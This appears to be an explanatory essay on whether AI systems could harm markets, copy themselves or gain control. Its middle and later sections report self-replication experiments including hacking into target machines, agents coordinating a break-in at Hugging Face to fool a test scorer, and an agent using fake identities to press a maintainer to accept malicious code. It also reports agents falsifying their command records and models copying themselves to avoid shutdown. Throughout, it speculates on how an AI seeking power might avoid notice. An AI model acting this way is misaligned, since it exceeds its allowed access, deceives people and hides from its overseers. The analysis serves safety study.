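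Trading programs based on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might react alike without any practice together, because firms that rented the same model would start with the same tendencies. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding, or copying the crowd. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described this work in a speech reported in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*.

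### What regulators have found

The Bank of England reported in April 2025 that trading models acting entirely on their own did not yet seem to be in widespread use. But interest in AI was growing quickly, and the Bank cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now concerned AI. People in the industry told the IMF that herding and market concentration were the top risks of using more generative AI in markets.

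The Bank also worried that a trading model might learn that it makes more money during a crisis and then act to make crises more likely. The model might manipulate prices without its human manager intending or knowing about it. Managers may find this hard to check, since about half of the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

Regulators might not notice if AI traders were already trading in step. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), shows that few respondents collected data on whether AI was causing prices or trades to move together. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

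Breeden said that, as of June 2026, firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents reacting the same way to the same trigger "could amplify volatility in stress", and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything they did. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, the Bank was considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

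British lawmakers had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI risks. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenarios and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make markets less liquid (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). These warnings rest mostly on reasoning about how such agents might behave, since few firms yet let them trade freely.

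### From a fall in prices to lost jobs

The size of a market crash is a poor guide to the harm it does. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall ever, but no recession followed. The crisis of 2008 began with losses on home loans and spread through banks, and US unemployment reached 10 per cent the next year. The main difference was that the losses in 2008 spread further among people and firms that had borrowed.

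Borrowing can force investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $400 million and buys shares worth $500 million. Its lender requires that the shares be worth no more than five times the fund's own money. If the shares lose 5 per cent of their value, they are worth $475 million, but the fund still owes $400 million, so its own money has shrunk to $75 million. It may now hold only 5 × $75 million = $375 million of shares. The lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral, and if the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $100 million of shares.

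In general, if the fund holds assets worth *A*, the lender allows assets of up to *L* times the fund's own money, and prices fall by a fraction *d*, the forced sale is

*A* × *d* × (*L* − 1).

The first loss of $25 million led to sales four times as large, which may lower prices further and bring more margin calls. If every dollar of forced sales reduces the value of such funds' holdings by *m* dollars, each round of losses is *m*(*L* − 1) times the one before. With *L* = 5 and *m* = 0.1, each round is 40 per cent of the last, and total losses level off at about 1.7 times the first loss. With *L* = 12 and the same *m*, each round is 10 per cent larger than the last, and the fall continues until somebody steps in. These invented figures illustrate why regulators watch borrowing closely.

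Trading halts work at this stage because they give people time to check the news, find cash and return with offers to buy. Since the flash crash, US exchanges have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again if it falls by 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. However long the halt, a fund that owes money when trading stops will still owe it when trading resumes. Exchanges can also cancel trades to undo obvious errors, but only before the buyers have sold the shares on.

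If margin calls continue, a central bank can lend money or buy assets. In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply, which led to margin calls on pension funds. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, driving prices down further. The Bank of England stopped this cycle of forced selling by buying about £19 billion of bonds in just over two weeks.

The next danger is a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they fear that others will do so first. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The US government then guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and the central bank offered emergency loans to other banks. Many countries insure ordinary deposits to make such runs less likely.

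When banks lose money, or fear that they will, they lend less, which puts jobs at risk. A company that can't borrow may be unable to pay its suppliers and staff, even if its business is sound, so a crash in AI shares could harm people who own none. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported the Bank's view that a sharp correction could reduce Britain's economic output by up to 2.2 percentage points.

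To do severe harm through a price shock, an AI would have to find a financial system with a lot of borrowing and get past several defences, or strike faster than governments could respond. An attack on the computers that record payments and ownership might be more damaging, because a central bank can supply cash to a bank that has run short, but the cash would not restore account records that nobody trusts.

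### Would a crash help an AI?

An AI could make money by betting on a fall in prices and then causing one, but the returns on a brief shock are modest. If an AI had bet $1 billion on a fall in the S&P 500 just before the false AP tweet in 2013, and closed the bet at the lowest point, it would have made about $10 million. That would be enough to hire people or rent servers, but not to buy a chip factory. A larger bet would earn more but attract more attention, because investigators can look up who bet heavily shortly before a false report. The SEC was soon looking into the 2013 tweet, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick.

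A much deeper crash could make such a bet worthless. To collect, the AI would need the losing side to pay, the exchange to honour the trade, and a bank to keep the money available. Any of them might fail in a severe crisis, and a government might freeze suspicious accounts. An AI with cash in a safe place could do better by waiting to buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners, although a person or company would probably have to hold them on its behalf.

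Financial disruption threatens the AI's electricity less than its money. When PG&E, California's largest electricity company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, it kept supplying its customers. Courts usually keep such companies running because people depend on them. A bankrupt data centre is also worth more to its creditors with its servers running, but a new owner could use the chips for something other than the AI. An AI that was secretly renting servers would lose them if its bank account were closed.

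New chips and data centres are much more exposed to a market crash, because AI companies are borrowing heavily to pay for them. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that the high prices of AI shares depend partly on continued access to finance. A crash could therefore delay the machines that a self-sufficient AI would need. An AI that planned to replace people would have a strong reason to keep markets calm until its robots and chip factories were ready. AI Impacts argues similarly that such an AI would have reason to keep engineers alive.

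That restraint requires an AI that plans ahead and aims to preserve itself. The Bank of England worries about a trading model that learns that crises are profitable, and such a model might do neither. Its training would reward immediate profit and would not teach it that a falling market could threaten the power supply to its servers.

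## AI agents using existing computers and human help

A trading program runs on its owner's computers and stops when the owner turns it off. An AI that could copy itself onto other people's computers would be harder to stop, and it could spread without new chips. Researchers have tested whether language models can copy themselves this way. In July 2026, AI agents went beyond their tests and acted against real companies and people without being asked.

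### Tests of software replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built RepliBench, a set of tests covering the separate jobs an AI would have to do to copy itself: getting money and renting a computer, obtaining its own weights (the numbers a model has learned), starting a copy on the new computer, and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the best model from early 2023 scored under 5 per cent across 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models had scored over 60 per cent.

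AISI still thought that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks were simplified, and where it could, AISI used imitations of outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies. The best models were fairly good at getting money and computers, but struggled to start a copy and keep access to the machine. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. If there were eleven steps and each had a 60 per cent chance of working, about one attempt in 275 would succeed. An AI could easily try again, and about 190 attempts would give it a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only if nobody reacted to the failures.

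AISI designed RepliBench mainly to show when a model is safe. A model that can't do the component tasks of replication probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Rising scores are therefore less reassuring, but they don't prove that replication would work.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process of self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 freely downloadable models to a program that let them type commands, told each one to copy itself onto another device, and did not intervene. Each model had ten tries. Eleven of the 32 produced at least one working copy that ran separately from the original. Larger models tended to do better. One with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 10 per cent of its tries, while one with 123 billion succeeded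 in 70 per cent.

"No human intervention" describes what happened after the researchers gave the instruction. They had already supplied the connecting program, the weights, and a target device that had basic software and that the AI could access. The "devices" were isolated environments on a server the researchers ran. The researchers mostly chose open models because a copy of a system built on one of OpenAI's closed models would still depend on OpenAI's servers and would stop working if OpenAI switched them off. In another test, some systems copied themselves without being told to after finding signs that people planned to shut them down.

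### Breaking in first

Pan and colleagues gave their models access to the second computer, but in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues from the AI safety group Palisade Research required the models to break into it. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy on the second computer answered questions, and they excluded attempts in which the model refused to take part. The table gives their results for seven of the ten models they tested, along with the rates if refusals count as failures.

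| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Refusals matter less for the two Qwen models, because anyone can download them and, as AISI notes, removing a downloaded model's refusals costs little. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead of copying themselves. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a vulnerable computer and set up an AI there. That is most of the work of replication, but it leaves out stealing its own weights from Anthropic.

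Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and stopped the experiment after the third copy. A larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B gives a better idea of how often such a chain might happen. Its success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. The researchers began each stage from a copy that had worked. Without that help, about one attempt in 1,000 would have completed all three stages.

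The target computers were easy to break into because each had a single known type of weakness and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, other experts pointed out that the copying would be conspicuous. The weights took up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. The targets also had data-centre GPUs, which most computers lack.

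These limits affect whether copies could spread faster than people removed them. If each copy attacks *n* suitable computers and succeeds with probability *s*, it produces

*n* × *s*

new copies on average. The number of copies grows only if this is more than 1. At a success rate of 6 per cent, each copy would need to find 17 suitable computers before somebody shut it down, and at 33 per cent it would need four. A suitable computer here has weak security, an expensive GPU and an owner who isn't watching. There may be plenty of them in the world, but nobody has counted. Karnofsky's argument that AIs could find servers nobody knew to switch off also depends on how well the copies could hide, which these experiments did not test.

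*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) examined whether copies of a model could persist and spread to different kinds of computer. It found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty keeping track of earlier information. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested something closer to biological reproduction, in which a small model teaches a new one from its own output. Small models could evolve this way, but Hintze concluded that the method remained technically and economically infeasible for a large one. An escaped AI would probably spread as exact copies for now, so improving itself would take a separate effort and far more computing power.

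A model's ability to copy itself is also distinct from its tendency to do so. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that models with identical success rates at replication can pose very different risks. If a model copies itself only when instructed to, the danger comes mainly from people who would give that instruction.

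AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules while replication scores have risen. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy listed replication as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI now studies replication without using the results to decide whether to release a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test designed to keep them off the internet. Cotra was one of the independent investigators.

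In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of those 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave notes for each other in a shared system for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

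The agents attacked to pass the test. They had already worked out the flags by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had done it. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI's version did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators found that agents joined the attack because they expected it to help the group, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. At least one agent refused to take part, and a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted people to honour the passage containing its refusal.

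According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private collections of code, and accessed passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and bring in outside experts. This harm was far less severe than what scenario writers describe, although agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done more.

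The agents had no robots and no money, and nobody knowingly helped them. They used OpenAI's chips and electricity, security flaws in several companies' software, a rented computing account belonging to another company's customer, and passwords that people had left on the public internet. In most of the scenarios described earlier, an AI gets people's help by paying, persuading or deceiving them, but these agents got a useful amount of help from people's mistakes.

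Several things ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at once, including those of all the main coordinators, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of research computers. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.

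So people could still stop these agents by switching off the tests they were running in, as the argument about unplugging a troublesome AI predicts. But they were slow to realise that they should. An AI doesn't have to hide very well if the people who see its activity don't understand it. On 27 June, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff had traced it to agents using the same kind of message board, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.

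The incident is much stronger evidence about harm than about control or replacement, since it shows that agents can get into a real company's systems from a place where their makers thought they were confined. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot". The incident is weak evidence about control, because the agents controlled only some computers for a few days, and no people. It is weaker still about replacement, because the agents were no closer to running without OpenAI's data centres at the end than at the beginning.

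### A maintainer who refused

AISI had its own incident two weeks later, and this one involved an attempt to manipulate people. To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI had seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* identified 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the task.

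All 19 came from ten runs. Nine were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 44 runs, which used five other models, produced none. One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the activity.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, where maintainers check each proposed change before accepting it. The agent researched the maintainers and used several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to other people, hoping that they or their AI assistants would run them. One recipient suspected a trick and opened the code in a secure environment.

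AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had small effects. The agents depended on AISI's computers and public websites, and the most serious plan also needed one maintainer's approval. The maintainer refused, which blocked that plan, but the agent kept running until AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, about three days after the behaviour began.

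This is close to the test that no ethics committee would approve, in which an AI presses somebody to break an important rule at work. But one refusal is weak evidence that an AI can't persuade such a maintainer. A refusal would be very likely if the AI had a 5 per cent chance of success, and would still happen half the time if it had a 50 per cent chance. The agent's methods are more informative than its failure. It invented people who supported its request, and so tried to weaken the protection that comes from asking a colleague.

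AISI urged caution about what the agent intended. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed, though it also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone. AISI could not tell when the agent knew it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the exercise, but the maintainer would have been deceived either way.

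### People for hire

An AI can also get people to act for it by paying them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a 2023 safety document, describes an early example. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers operated the website on the model's behalf, but the deception worked even though the worker had good reason to be suspicious.

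In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs staff did the physical work of filling the shelves when it asked them to. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. The staff did what the model asked because their employer had agreed to the experiment, so the experiment shows only that people will carry out an AI's orders when a company has arranged for them to.

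RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is closer to an open market. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can hire them for jobs such as collecting a parcel, attending a meeting or taking a photograph. Within weeks, the site was advertising hundreds of thousands of people for hire.

That number is how many people filled in a form, not how many received an offer, finished a job or got paid. A reporter for Wired magazine who offered his services that month earned nothing, and found that much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. This is only one person's experience, and the site may have become busier since then. But it is a better guide to the first weeks than the sign-ups, because it shows what happened after someone signed up.

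Even a completed job may have been a person's idea rather than an AI's. An agent needs an account and money, and a person usually supplies both. If someone tells an agent to hire a courier and it does so through the website, it has done the work of a booking app. An AI acting for its own reasons would have to choose the job itself, pay with money its owner hadn't set aside for it, and keep the worker from asking awkward questions. No published count of the site's jobs distinguishes between these two cases.

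If a market for AI agents to hire people grew, it would help an AI most in causing harm. An AI could split a dangerous plan into errands that each look innocent, and someone who collects a parcel or plugs in a small device may have no idea what it is for. The market would be much less useful for keeping a power grid running, because the people who know the equipment already have employers.

### Users who defended GPT-4o

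Some people have volunteered their efforts to keep an AI running. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite petitions and another campaign. One reason it gave was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be several hundred thousand people.

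These users had lost a product that they liked and used every day, and they campaigned to get it back. People have also campaigned to save television programmes and bring back discontinued foods. The users' campaign can be explained without assuming that they were obeying the model. Evidence of obedience would be people doing something because the model asked, especially something they would otherwise have refused to do.

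Users' affection could still help an AI that wanted to stay in operation. OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o in 2025 partly because unhappy customers are bad for business, and GPT-4o did not have to plan this. An AI that did plan could make itself lovable and let its users argue for it. Unlike the opinions in the persuasion trials, users' attachment to GPT-4o came from months of conversation, and it lasted long enough for some of them to campaign again half a year later.

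Users in the campaign could write letters and cancel subscriptions, but they couldn't keep the model running, because OpenAI's staff controlled the servers. The company retired the model once few enough customers were choosing it. An AI seeking control might therefore gain more from a few dozen loyal engineers at the data centre than from several hundred thousand devoted customers.

### Which cases become known

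The public gets a selective picture of these cases. News coverage reported the best result from the Palisade tests, 81 per cent, far more readily than the zeros for GPT-5. A website that sells human labour to AI agents benefits if people think agents are already buying it. AI companies may benefit from stories about how powerful their models are, even embarrassing ones, but they may also want to keep embarrassing stories quiet.

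Counting the uneventful cases helps to correct for this. AISI published the total number of runs, so readers can see that 112 of the 122 stayed within the limits of the task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its test, and only about 1,200 used the message board. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. Readers could therefore get the impression from a headline that the behaviour was rare, as it was among all the agents, or very common, as it was among those in regular contact with the group.

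Both incidents also happened under unusual conditions, in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. The agents most involved at OpenAI used a research model that the company never intended to release. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. An ordinary AI office assistant would probably behave this way far less often than the agents in these tests did.

Other distortions make the problem look smaller than it is. Incidents that nobody notices go unreported, and OpenAI's staff saw pieces of this incident for weeks without understanding them. AISI is now searching its past tests for behaviour it missed. The agents' records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 records and found at least 96 in which an agent had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the examples they saw were small trials, but they could not rule out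 better-hidden examples.

Outside scrutiny also had limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators took no payment and wrote that, except where noted, the company had left out nothing else important. They also admitted they worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The reader who wanted to honour the agent that refused called the terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested that the law should require companies to accept independent investigations after serious incidents.

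An AI would be hardest to notice if it got help without breaking any rule that security teams monitor. An agent that rented a server with its owner's bank card, or hired a courier for an errand its owner had not requested, would set off no alarm and might appear only as a line on a bill. Cloud companies and hiring sites could look for such cases by asking customers to confirm a sample of their agents' purchases.
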